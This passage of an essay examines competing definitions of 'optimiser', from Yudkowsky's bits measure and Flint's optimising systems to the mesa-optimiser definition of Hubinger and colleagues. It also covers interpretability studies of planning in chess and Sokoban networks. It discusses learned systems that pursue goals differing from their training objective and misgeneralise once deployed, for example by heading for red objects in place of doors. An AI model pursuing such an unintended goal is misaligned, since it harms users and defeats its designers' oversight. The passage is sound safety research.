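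One reader of the essay objected to treating a high score as evidence of an optimiser. If every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The measure gives the probability of the result without optimisation, but an observer also needs its probability with optimisation.

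### The bottle cap and the liver

In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, published two counterexamples to definitions of this kind, among which he included Yudkowsky's and one by Caspar Oesterheld. He wanted a better definition for detecting dangerous systems, one of the four jobs for a definition. Someone might train a neural network to control a machine without realising that the network itself searches for actions that score well on its own standard, which might agree with the designer's during training and differ from it later. Filan hoped for a definition that people could check against a program's source code before running it.

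His first example, which he credits largely to Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. The water stays in the bottle much more reliably with the cap than without it, so by the definition the cap optimises for keeping it there.

The cap can score highly on Yudkowsky's measure. Suppose that a sealed room contains ten molecules of water and a bottle that takes up one thousandth of the room. Without a cap, each molecule eventually has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the bottle at a given moment, so the chance that all ten are there is (1/1,000)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. A cap that keeps them all inside therefore scores −log₂(10⁻³⁰), or about 100 bits, which is five times the score of the one-in-a-million result. Filan thought that the cap was not optimising anything and was only a rigid object, designed by an optimiser that wanted the water to stay in the bottle.

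Yudkowsky's second requirement already excludes the bottle cap, as Filan acknowledged, because calling it a rigid object of a certain shape is simpler than calling it an optimiser. This defence is closer to relativising, which makes the verdict depend on a stated observer, description or boundary, than to monster-barring, although it too uses an extra clause to remove the awkward object. Yudkowsky published his clause ten years before Filan's post and illustrated it with the coin, whereas Delta wrote his clauses after seeing the counterexamples. Yudkowsky also accepted the consequences of relativising, writing that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of a human being as wanting anything, because it could model the human brain like the moving parts of a machine.

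Filan was uneasy about the reply because he thought a system that falls short of the best result in complicated ways should still count as an optimiser, even if its source code makes it easy to predict. The clause also defeats his purpose, because anyone who has the source code can compute a program's behaviour mechanically, and would then have no reason to call any program an optimiser. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay had already raised this problem. One mentioned a new program that played provably correct checkers, and thought Yudkowsky's argument implied that playing checkers takes no optimisation. Another replied that a problem can require optimisation even if someone already knows the solution.

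A commenter on Filan's post took an extreme version of the relativising reply, claiming that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who do not know how something works. The commenter compared bacteria with the bubbles in boiling water. Bubbles appear, grow, travel towards lower pressure, split and vanish, but nobody sees them as agents, supposedly because everyone knows they are only water vapour. Filan answered with the UCB algorithm, a standard method for choosing repeatedly between options whose payoffs are uncertain. He said that even if he understood a device running UCB down to its physics and could rebuild it at will, it would still seem to him to be optimising. If other people share this judgement, ignorance is not what makes something seem like an optimiser.

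Filan's second example was his own liver, for which we have no simple mechanical description. Without a working liver he would die and earn nothing, so the liver makes his bank balance much higher. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to imagine how the liver could make him much richer by behaving differently. His liver therefore optimises his bank balance under the definition. Filan thought it more correct to say that the liver breaks down toxins, builds proteins and makes chemicals for digestion, even though this describes its behaviour less precisely.

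Another commenter tried to save the definition by noting that optimisers had produced both the cap and the liver. They proposed that if a goal is achieved much better because a system exists, the system is "downstream from an optimizer" of that goal, whether or not it is an optimiser itself. This is monster-adjustment, because it keeps the facts about the cap and the liver but redescribes them as confirming the rule. Filan replied that natural selection, or the Earth's crust, would then be downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. The commenter added that the system must come causally after the optimiser, and expected to need further conditions. Beta's list of exceptions to Euler's formula grew in the same way, and he could never know that it was complete. Someone else suggested that the liver affects the bank balance only through its owner's health, so it is better described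 as a health optimiser, but admitted that this needs a penalty for complicated goals, since otherwise every object optimises for exactly the physical effects it has.

A more promising suggestion was to compare the ordinary cap with an imaginary superintelligent one that has manufacturing arms and is determined to stay on its bottle. Both caps keep the water in while the bottle stands on a table, but only the superintelligent cap would still do so if people tried hard to remove it. The caps differ in the range of circumstances in which they succeed, and looking at results in only one set of circumstances does not reveal that difference.

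### Flint's replacement

Two years later, Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, built a definition around that kind of difference. He does not look for an optimiser that acts on something else. He considers a closed physical system that contains everything involved, and asks how its configuration changes over time. It is an optimising system if there are two sets of configurations, a basin of attraction B and a much smaller target set T, such that

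- from any starting point in B, the system tends to end up in T;
- it still tends to end up in T if something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly changes it by a small step in the direction that lowers (x² − 2)². Starting from 1, the guess rises towards 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back down, and the final answer is the same. Most programs don't recover like this. If someone overwrites a variable that a web server is using, the server will probably crash or return the wrong page. Like the square-root program, a team building a house fits Flint's definition, because if someone removes a wall during the night, the builders will replace it the next day.

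Flint adds three ways of comparing optimising systems. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance, and how severe, a system can withstand while still heading for its target. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A robot is clearly separate from the vase it moves, but a tree growing to its full height does not divide so clearly. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it an optimising system. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot move the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change will make a ball roll anywhere but the bottom of its valley.

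Flint drops the definition by results, along with the assumption that every case of optimisation has an optimiser, and offers a more exact concept in its place. His overall response is surrender followed by explication, though his treatment of the individual counterexamples varies more.

Flint gives two reasons why the capped bottle is not an optimising system. First, he takes both the basin and the target to be the configurations with all the water inside, so the target is no smaller than the basin. Second, if someone moves a molecule out of the bottle, nothing brings it back. He compares the bottle to a rock on a beach, which stays in one piece but does not assemble itself from scattered molecules. He regards the second reason as a restatement of the first, but it is more informative because anyone could check it by moving a molecule. Requiring a system to recover from disturbances is also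 not monster-barring, because the same requirement separates the square-root program from the web server and the builders from a table of billiard balls.

Flint answers the liver example differently, by denying that one can always ask which part of a system does the optimising. He agrees that a person trying to earn money and the surrounding economy form an optimising system, because the person can overcome many obstacles. A car will not move without its fuel pump, but he thinks it would be a mistake to ask whether the pump is the true "engine of locomotion". He proposes to "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and ask only about whole systems.

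This is exception-barring by a single large restriction. Flint accepts that it is absurd to call the liver an optimiser of a bank balance, and limits the theory to whole systems, where the question cannot arise. The Teacher objected that Beta's restriction to convex polyhedra excluded cases in which the formula was still true, and the same objection applies here. On Flint's own account of duality, the robot is clearly the part that does the optimising and the vase is not, but limiting the theory to whole systems excludes this verdict along with the absurd one.

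Alex Altair tries to locate the optimiser within a system in *Optimizer*, a page of the wiki he writes for the agent foundations group Dovetail. If two states of the system differ only in one region, and only one of them leads to optimisation, he takes that as good evidence that the region contains the optimiser. This test works for the robot and the vase, but it brings back Filan's counterexample. Two worlds can differ only in whether Filan's liver is healthy, and he earns money only in the one where it is. Altair is not sure that his test is sufficient, though for a different reason. He points out that one could construct a system in which changing any single part leads to optimisation, but changing several parts together does not.

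Flint's idea of retargetability may handle the liver better, although he does not apply it to that case. Damage to the liver can stop someone from earning money, but no small change to it will make the same person pursue another goal with equal skill, whereas a small change to the brain might. A test could therefore be based on where an intervention would redirect the system instead of where it would break it.

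Flint's third difficult case is the universe, which he concludes is not an optimising system, or is at most an extremely weak one. By the second law of thermodynamics, it moves towards maximum disorder from almost any state, so its basin is enormous. But nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to maximum disorder, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. Flint needed no new clause for this case, because his definition already required a small target. His hesitation does show that he never says how small the target must be. One commenter thought that getting nearly everything into the target should count as strong optimisation, but this confuses the share of starting points that reach the target, which is very high for the universe, with how narrow the target is.

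The second law is another difficulty, because it implies that every house, tree and computer in a sealed chamber will eventually decay into a uniform gas, so strictly speaking nothing stays in its target set. Flint suggests assuming an outside source of power, or considering only what happens up to some time T. This is also exception-barring, but of the harmless kind the Teacher allowed. As Flint points out, people say a thermostat keeps a house warm without adding that the house will one day disintegrate.

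### Who chooses the basin

The most detailed criticism of Flint's definition came in a comment that changed the bottle cap slightly, so that it lets water molecules into the bottle but not out. Molecules outside bounce around the room until they happen to hit the cap, and eventually all of them are inside. This system counts as optimising if the basin is the whole room, but not if the basin is the set of configurations with all the water in the bottle, as in Flint's analysis. Whether the system counts as optimising therefore seems to depend on which basin the analyst chooses.

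Flint does not measure his systems in bits, but one can apply Yudkowsky's formula to the target's share of the basin. For the ten molecules in the earlier example, the score depends on which basin is chosen. If the basin is "inside the bottle", the target is the whole basin and the score is −log₂(1), which is 0. If the basin is the room, the target is 10⁻³⁰ of it and the score is about 100 bits.

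The objection is much weaker if the analyst chooses only the target, and the basin is defined as the set of all configurations from which the system actually reaches it. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematical study of how systems change over time, usually defines a basin this way. The table applies this rule to the ten molecules.

| Set-up | Target | Basin | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cap | All ten in the bottle | All ten in the bottle | 0 |
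| One-way cap | All ten in the bottle | Anywhere in the room | 99.7 |
| No bottle | Some in each half of the room | Anywhere in the room | 0.003 |

The ordinary cap now scores 0 without a special stipulation, because it cannot bring any molecules back. The last row is a small version of Flint's universe. The molecules spread out from almost any start, but 1,022 of the 1,024 ways of distributing them between the two halves already meet the target.

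Under this rule a basin can also be smaller than its author supposed. Flint describes the basin of his square-root program as every number the computer can store. But a guess of −1 leads to −1.414, the other minimum of (x² − 2)², and a guess of 0 returns 0 immediately because the slope there is zero.

The same commenter used a satellite to show that the choice of target remains open. Flint says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimising system because it has no tendency to return if something pushes it into a different orbit, though later in the essay he uses a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a stable loop. The commenter proposed another target, a scorched pile of junk on the Earth's surface. Atmospheric drag slowly brings the satellite down from a wide range of orbits, so relative to that target it is like a ball in a valley. If the satellite has thrusters that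 keep it in place, it is an optimising system relative to its orbit and the drag is a disturbance, but if the target is the pile of junk, the thrusters are the disturbance.

Flint's billiard table raises the same problem. He excludes it because moving one ball changes where all the balls come to rest. But the balls still come to rest even if disturbed on the way, and states with no motion are a tiny part of all the combinations of positions and speeds. The table therefore meets his definition if its target is "all the balls at rest".

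A defender can answer that the question is incomplete until someone names a target. This makes the definition relative to a target, which is less of a problem here than for Yudkowsky's clause, because two people who agree on the target and the basin can still find out whether the system moves from the basin to the target. But the definition still covers a great many systems. A review of *The ground of optimization* on the same website argued that Flint had redefined the attractor, a standard concept in dynamical systems theory, and that his clause about disturbances was redundant, since a system that is still inside the basin after a disturbance will reach the target by the definition of a basin.

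The reviewer's main complaint was that the definition included too much. Bacteria spread infection, and a warming climate can warm itself further, so a theory of "optimization risks" would have to cover pandemics and climate change along with AI. The reviewer thought the definition left out learning, which lets an agent steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

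In *Defining optimization*, Altair instead accepts the result. He agrees that very simple attractors are not what people usually have in mind, but "bite[s] this bullet" and counts them as optimisers, with agents as the more interesting kind. He defends the definition by stretching the concept, as Poinsot did when he redefined "convex" to admit his star-polyhedra. Flint had prepared for this move by separating optimising systems from goal-directed agents and placing trees only in the first class. The drawback is that "optimiser" no longer distinguishes the systems Filan was worried about, so "agent" has to distinguish them.

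The analyst must also choose which variables a target covers. Daniel C (2025), in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, points out that the basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different exact states of a closed system can never turn into the same exact state. Many starting points therefore cannot converge on one end point if the description includes every particle. A ball settles at the bottom of a valley because friction turns its motion into heat, and the pattern of heat still differs according to where the ball started. The starting points seem to merge only if the description leaves out the heat. The one-way cap is suspect for the same reason. It resembles Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper that sorts gas molecules, and Daniel C explains that such a demon must store a record of what it has sorted. A cap that stores no record and gives off no heat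 cannot work. Flint insists on studying closed systems down to their atoms, but his targets only make sense for some of the variables.

### Solvers that do not iterate

Flint's definition also seems to exclude some programs that plainly optimise. To find the minimum of x² − 6x + 10, a program can work out the derivative, 2x − 6, set it to zero and solve to get x = 3. It doesn't improve a guess step by step, so there is no current estimate to disturb.

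A commenter replied that the whole computer still passes through a series of physical states and that its initial state can serve as the starting point. On this reading the algebraic solver fits the definition, because it replaces whatever was in the output register with 3, and in that sense the computer moves from many configurations to a few. But the same is true of a program that only writes the number 3, and of a neural network that labels a photograph of a face, which Flint lists as an AI system that is not an optimising system. If overwriting a register is enough, the definition includes almost every program that finishes.

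Another problem affects solvers that do iterate. The comment *My biggest objection to this definition is that it inherently requires time* gives the example of a program that applies the quadratic formula and computes the square root by repeated approximation. Flint's definition identifies the search for the square root, which is only a subproblem, and misses the equation the program was meant to solve. The comment adds that an AI system might likewise iterate on subproblems and combine the answers to pursue a larger goal. An inspector using Flint's definition could then find a target inside the system without learning what the whole system was trying to do.

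### The Go player

The cap and the liver are cases of over-inclusion. Filan later described a case of under-inclusion in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, which he adapted from thought experiments about moral responsibility. In one of these, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided otherwise. She seems responsible even though she could not have avoided shooting him.

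In Filan's version, he is playing Go, thinking ahead and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. He does not know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays very badly or suddenly vanishes. If Filan has a 60 per cent chance of winning and Shin would have 95 per cent, removing Filan raises his side's chances by 35 percentage points. By the definition, he is not optimising for a win, and if anything he is optimising for a loss.

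A commenter was not sure that the example succeeded. If Filan's only goal were for his side to win, failing to hand over to Shin would be a real shortcoming, but perhaps his goal is to win by himself, and he is pursuing that well. This reply is monster-adjustment, since it changes the description of the goal until the case fits. The commenter saw that the method could make anyone an optimiser of whatever they happen to do, and wanted to allow only simple goals. But that restriction does not help when an agent is mistaken about its situation. The commenter imagined a woman who loves paintings and has overwhelming but false evidence that a button creates them, when it destroys them. Judged by the effects of pressing the button, her goal is to destroy paintings. Filan's ignorance of Shin is the same kind of mistake, so the commenter's own example counts against the reply.

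Filan thinks that Flint's definition handles the case, though perhaps only if his opponent is weaker than he is. The definition avoids the false verdict because it makes no comparison with a world without the player. But a closed system has to include Shin, who makes the system more robust. Flint can therefore say only that the players and the board together tend towards a win for Filan's side. Whether Filan himself is optimising is a question about one part of the system, like the question about the liver.

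### The definition Filan wanted

Flint's concept draws distinctions that measuring results cannot. In one of his examples, a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, and in another there is also a robot whose goal is to get the ball there. The outcome is the same in both, so Yudkowsky's formula gives both the same number of bits. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, only the second ball reaches the bottom, because the robot lifts it over. Small changes to the robot's memory could also make it carry the ball to the top. Robustness and retargetability therefore distinguish the robot from gravity, and Flint suggests that retargetability may point towards a concept similar to agency. These distinctions make his concept somewhat fruitful, as Carnap asked of an explication, but Carnap had general laws and theorems in mind, and Flint's essay does not prove any.

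Flint's definition also does not give Filan the mechanistic account he asked for. Filan thinks of agency as a matter of how a system works internally. He counted gradient ascent (the uphill counterpart of Flint's square-root program) as optimisation because he could see from the algorithm that every step improves the objective a little. Flint's definition concerns how a system behaves across many starting points and disturbances, and someone who has only the source code may have to run the program many times to find out. In a review of his own 2018 post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed a mechanistic definition, and that the post had not started a fruitful public conversation. Altair's wiki likewise reports that no formal definition of an optimising system is generally accepted, and lists the capped bottle among the cases that remain difficult.

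Work from 2025 looks inside the system for information about its surroundings. Researchers in agent foundations use a 2004 theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd on how far a controller can reduce the uncertainty about its surroundings. A controller that observes nothing can achieve some maximum reduction, and each further bit of reduction requires at least one bit of information about the state of the surroundings. Earplugs reduce noise without any such information, while noise-cancelling headphones have to register the incoming sound. An ordinary bottle cap is like the earplugs, so the theorem offers a principled way to separate it from a controller that responds to what it observes. But information is necessary, not sufficient, for exceeding the blind maximum, because a controller can have information and fail to use it.

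Daniel C argues that an agent can make part of the world more orderly in three ways: by releasing heat into the environment, by absorbing the disorder into its own memory, or by using information it already has. Daniel C measures disorder by the length of the shortest program that generates a complete description of the state. Under this measure, an agent's remaining capacity for optimisation is a property of its physical state, whatever an observer knows about it. Yudkowsky's criterion is not independent of the observer in this way. But the proposal measures how much optimising a system can do, and it provides no way to recognise an optimiser in a piece of source code.

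Yudkowsky's own account of optimisation still depends on an observer. In the wiki entry *Optimization*, which he last edited in May 2026, he calls optimisation "a viewpoint we take" on a process whose outcome is easier to predict by assuming that it has a target. Anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat them, but not which move it will make next. By contrast, one has to follow a ball down a rugged mountain from slope to slope to find out which pit it will get stuck in. He therefore considers Stockfish more of an optimiser than the ball, even though people could in principle know Stockfish in greater detail. This partly answers Filan's complaint about source code, since calculating every move is not the easiest way to predict who will win, even for someone who has the code. The entry also describes an optimisation process as one that searches for actions and plans that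 it predicts will hit its target. Searching and predicting happen inside a system, and the definition by results had left them out.

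## Defining an optimiser by internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser entirely by what happens inside it. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score highly on an objective function it explicitly represents.

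Under this definition, a system is an optimiser only if it runs an internal search, whatever results it produces. A bottle cap is therefore not an optimiser, although its designer searched for a design that worked. Most image classifiers are also produced by optimisation but don't optimise anything themselves.

Filan had asked for a definition that people could check against source code. The internal-search definition does concern the algorithm, but it is not exact enough for such a check. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the lack of a general and precise definition of "optimizer" made it hard to tell whether a given network was one.

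### What the definition was for

Training adjusts a neural network until it does well on an objective programmers have chosen. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser. If the resulting network runs a search of its own, they call it a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the programmers'. Suppose programmers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things. Nobody could tell which until it entered a maze with a blue door and some other red object.

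In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP, Hubinger explained why he had not defined optimisers by their behaviour. A network that searches and a network that follows heuristics (rules of thumb) can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. Training produces one or the other depending on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favour some networks over others that fit the data equally well. Filan objected that training mostly selects for behaviour, and that people could say little about what goes on inside networks. Hubinger agreed, but replied that selecting for behaviour cannot distinguish between networks that behave the same way.

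The definition let Hubinger and colleagues argue that training would sometimes favour networks that search. One of their arguments is about compression. Listing every turn in a long maze takes a lot of information, but a general method for solving mazes is short, so a training process that prefers simple programs might find the method even if it only ever sees one maze. Another argument concerns variety. Let P be the bits of optimisation that training supplies, N the number of situations that need completely different policies, and f(x) the bits it takes to find a network that can do x bits of optimisation for itself. Each situation then receives

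(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000, f(x) is 50x, and the network can do at most 10 bits of search. With 10 situations, a network that does no search gets 100 bits in each, and one that does 10 bits of search gets 60. With 100 situations, the network without search gets 10 bits in each and the one with search gets 15, so searching is better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions.

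They also noted that training which penalises slow programs would work against search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post, argues that when computing power is limited, search uses resources that could have run a better policy, and that ordinary training doesn't favour short programs nearly enough to make up for this.

The requirement of search is therefore partly a proof-generated concept, since the argument about training needs an internal property that inductive biases could favour. But the argument is much looser than a proof. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they are ultimately worried about optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is sufficient to produce coherent objectives, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

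### Three controllers in one maze

A small maze illustrates what the definition distinguishes. It is a three-by-three grid with squares numbered 1 to 9, row by row, and the exit at 9. Passages join 1–2, 2–5, 5–6, 3–6, 6–9, 4–7, 7–8 and 8–9, and walls block every other border. Three controllers can steer a robot through this maze.

- The searcher has a map that shows the walls and the exit. At each square it lists the routes that never visit a square twice, gives the highest score to the shortest route that reaches the exit, and takes the first step of that route.
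- The table has one stored move for each square, which a programmer obtained earlier by running the searcher: east from 1, 5, 7 and 8, and south from 2, 3, 4 and 6.
- The rule follower goes east if there is no wall in the way, and otherwise goes south. A person wrote this rule by hand.

All three controllers make the same move from every square, so an observer who watches the robot without timing it cannot tell which one it has. But Hubinger and colleagues count only the controller that searches as an optimiser. They say that a model which stores a separate answer for every input "will never be a mesa-optimizer". The table was produced by a search, as the bottle cap was, but it does not search when it selects a move.

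The controllers come apart if someone changes the maze and updates the searcher's map. The robot starts from square 1 in each case.

| Maze | Searcher | Table | Rule follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | Reaches 9 | Reaches 9 | Reaches 9 |
| Exit moved to 3 | Reaches 3 | Goes to 9 | Goes to 9 |
| Wall added at 5–6, passage opened at 5–8 | Reaches 9 | Gets stuck at 5 | Reaches 9 |

This supports Hubinger's claim that internal differences matter for behaviour in new situations. But a larger table could remove even these differences in behaviour. The grid has 12 internal borders, each either open or walled, so there are 4,096 possible layouts. The exit can be in any of nine squares and the robot in any of the other eight, so a table of 294,912 entries could copy the searcher in every three-by-three maze. Moving the exit would redirect the table just as easily as the searcher, but the table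 still would not be an optimiser.

A ten-by-ten grid has about 10⁵⁴ possible layouts, so nobody could build such a table. In practice, a system that can solve any large maze has to compute its route. The definition of an optimiser assumes that this computation will be a search.

### Harmful systems that do not search

Matthew Barnett challenged that assumption later in 2019 in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, arguing that the definition excludes humans, even though Hubinger and colleagues had used them as their main example of mesa-optimisers, with evolution as the base optimiser. Barnett thought that a brain usually considers at most three or four options before acting and so relies mostly on heuristics. He doubted that it compares even those options against an explicit objective.

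His other counterexample is an imaginary network that learns to navigate a maze containing chests and keys. During training, going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. The network could learn to follow a wall until it sees a key and then move towards it, which takes no search. If the designers later put the network where keys are useless, it would still collect them competently, and to an observer it would look like an agent that wants keys.

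In January 2020 Barnett described a lunar lander that had trained only with red landing pads. Its program checks whether the red ground is to the left, to the right or directly below, and fires its thrusters accordingly. If a crater is red and the pad is blue, the lander steers into the crater. It fails in the same way as the agent that learned to look for red things instead of doors, but its failure comes from a few conditional statements.

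Abram Demski had already criticised the definition on different grounds in *Selection vs Control* (2019). He distinguishes selection, in which a process can try out many options and only the final choice counts, from control, in which a system gets one attempt and every action has consequences. Simulated annealing, which repeatedly tests and revises a candidate solution, is an example of selection, while a heat-seeking missile is an example of control. The missile may have a simple model of where its target is, but if it calculates its course from a formula, it does not search, so by the definition it has no goal. Plants also achieve complicated things in complicated environments, apparently without representing a target.

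Demski split the concept of an optimiser into selection and control, much as Carnap split probability, rather than count the missile as an optimiser in the same sense as simulated annealing. He recommended studying the dangers of each kind separately. He thought a system that controls without searching might be badly misaligned, but not because it had explicitly planned to betray its designers. He also noted that the two kinds overlap. A chess program controls a real game, in which it cannot take moves back, by selecting among simulated moves. By the end of the post, he wondered whether selection and control were two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system.

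### How little can count as a search

Barnett's key collector could also show that the definition is too broad. The network scores each possible move and picks the one with the highest score, which he describes as the only selection in the whole process. If this counts as a search over outputs, the key collector is an optimiser after all, and so is almost any network that picks one answer from several.

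A defender can reply that most such scores do not measure an objective. A classifier's score for "cat" indicates how well the label fits the picture, not how good it would be to say "cat". But this reply does not exclude a deep Q-network, a common kind of learning agent that estimates the future reward from each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. It evaluates options by an objective that is at least approximately its programmers' own. The garden sprinkler, which scores its settings against a stored target, fits the definition even better.

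Hubinger and colleagues evidently did not mean to include such cases. They say that a deep Q-network good enough at chess would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, "producing a mesa-optimizer". That remark would make no sense if taking the largest score were enough to make the network a mesa-optimizer, so they must have had a stricter idea of search in mind than the one they wrote down. To say later that comparing a few scores was never really search would be monster-barring, although the remark about chess shows that the idea would not be new.

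One could treat search as a matter of degree, but it is not obvious what to count. By Yudkowsky's measure, choosing the best of four moves scores 2 bits. The searcher in a large maze may compare thousands of routes before choosing one of four moves, but that move also scores 2 bits. The number of options a system evaluates before it acts would be a better measure, but someone has to look inside the system and decide what counts as an option.

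### Keeping, widening or dropping the definition

Hubinger responded to Barnett mainly by keeping the definition and narrowing the claim about risk. He accepted that simple systems like the lander could go wrong without search, but thought that a system would need optimisation to be capable enough, across enough situations, to pose a serious risk. He said he was quite uncertain about this. His response is a form of exception-barring that restricts the claim in one large step, from harmful learned behaviour in general to the behaviour of highly capable systems. Hubinger treated the restriction as provisional, which was the Teacher's test, but he did not prove that every system this capable must use optimisation.

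Hubinger tried monster-adjustment on the lander, suggesting that an agent built from conditional statements could be an optimiser whose objective changes from case to case. Barnett replied with the example of a person who has instructions to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. He argued that one can invent an objective that this person maximises, but the instructions are a better description. He added that one could also describe a calculator as maximising the probability of whatever its source code makes it output. Hubinger and colleagues had made almost the same point earlier by noting that bottle caps are perfect at behaving like bottle caps.

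A commenter defended the definition against the human counterexample by describing three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape, and Carol would leave only if she found a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on an escape plan. Psychologically he resembles Carol, but a prison architect should worry about him almost as much as about Alice. The commenter concluded that a system is dangerous if explicit optimisation for a bad goal accounts for any significant part of its behaviour. This is also monster-adjustment, since it redescribes people as part-time searchers, but it has independent support that Rho's hidden edges lacked, because people do sometimes sit down and compare plans. The defence doesn't help with the key collector, which never searches for a route.

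Another proposal was to widen "mesa-optimiser" to any network that people can usefully interpret as having goals, as Dennett suggested for agents. This is concept-stretching by defenders of the term. The key collector and human beings would both qualify, and one could still say that a network's goal differs from the one it was trained on. But the arguments about compression and variety are about search and give no reason to expect a network that merely looks goal-directed, so defenders would need new arguments for how training produces such networks.

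Barnett kept the concern behind the definition but preferred to drop the term for most purposes and talk about "malign generalization", which happens when a system trained on one objective does something in use that is worse than failing completely. He argued that until people understand a problem, it is safer to describe it by what they can observe. Otherwise they might, for example, rely on tools for extracting a network's objective when the network has no explicit one.

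Rohin Shah placed these positions on three levels. At the most general level, a system behaves badly in new situations for any reason. At the middle level, its behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of an unintended goal, which researchers now usually call goal misgeneralisation. At the most specific level, it contains an explicit search, a model of the world and a utility function. Shah wanted people to worry about the middle level, but thought the 2019 paper had left most of its readers worrying about the most specific.

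One of the paper's co-authors largely agreed with him. The co-author separated two claims that the paper had combined, that agents are well described as optimisers and that a system's goals can differ from the criterion that selected it. He was happy to drop the first and thought the second held on any reasonable account of goals. The Teacher approved of checking which assumptions an argument needs. A system's goals can differ from its training criterion even if the system does not search, but the argument that training tends to create searchers does depend on search. Moving to the middle level therefore helps to describe the danger but makes it harder to predict when it will arise.

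### Look-ahead in a chess network

When Barnett and Hubinger had this exchange, neither could give an example of a network and show what it was doing internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a hand-written search program, but the paper studies the network alone, which takes in one position and gives a probability for every legal move. Without the search program, the network still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

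The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker network did not, since these were the most likely to need look-ahead. They then used activation patching, which replaces some of the numbers a network computes for one input with those it computed for a slightly different input, to see how much the output changes. Leela processes each square of the board separately, so they could do this one square at a time. The important square was the one the player would move to on their second move, after the opponent's reply. Patching it in the tenth of the network's 15 layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

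Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from this later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in that component to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a probe, a small program, to predict the later move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when they trained it on a copy of the network with random weights.

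This version of Leela learned by imitating the results of searches that an earlier version had run, which put it in much the same position as the table in the maze. Yet it did not become a lookup table. This partly supports the 2019 prediction that a network would have to learn something like a search to play chess well. But Jenner and colleagues did not claim to have found a search, since they tested only whether the network represents one line of play, not whether it compares several.

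Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, filled part of that gap with evidence that Leela considers several sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of look-ahead on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead had failed there or been overridden. It concluded that learned priors, the network's built-up preferences for certain kinds of move, can override look-ahead. The 2019 definition does not cover this possibility because it assumes that a system that searches will act on the result.

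### Planning in Sokoban networks

Researchers better understand networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes on to targets and can make a level unsolvable with one wrong push. These networks learn from reward alone, without a built-in planner. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that one of these networks contains a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and affects what it does. The network also walks in circles at the start of some levels, which gives it more time to compute before it commits to a course of action.

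*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network makes these plans. The network has sets of numbers, called path channels, that are laid out like the game board and each associated with a direction. A high number at a square means a box there will go in that direction. The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so an alternative can take over. If two routes conflict, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

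Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. The researchers could also change the network's action by editing its plan, which worked 86.3 per cent of the time when they edited the channels that track boxes. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

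These results weaken the suggestion that trained networks contain nothing but heuristics. They also show that the definition combines properties that can occur separately: representing future actions, comparing alternatives, and scoring them by an explicit objective. Both the chess and the Sokoban networks represent future actions. The Sokoban network clearly discards some routes in favour of others, and Leela seems to consider alternatives too. The explicit objective is much harder to find. A defender could treat the strength of a route's signal in the Sokoban network as its score. But that strength partly reflects tendencies stored in the network's weights, such as turning only when it cannot go straight on, and these look more like Barnett's heuristics than an objective function.

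The findings have therefore made parts of the definition testable, but they count against using it to sort networks into those that optimise and those that don't. They also suggest that an inspector may be able to read a network's plans but not its objective. Reading the plans of the agent trained on red doors would reveal its mistake only in a maze where the door and the red object were in different places, because in every training maze a plan to reach one would be the same as a plan to reach the other.

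## Attributing goals: the twitching robot and the demand for simplicity

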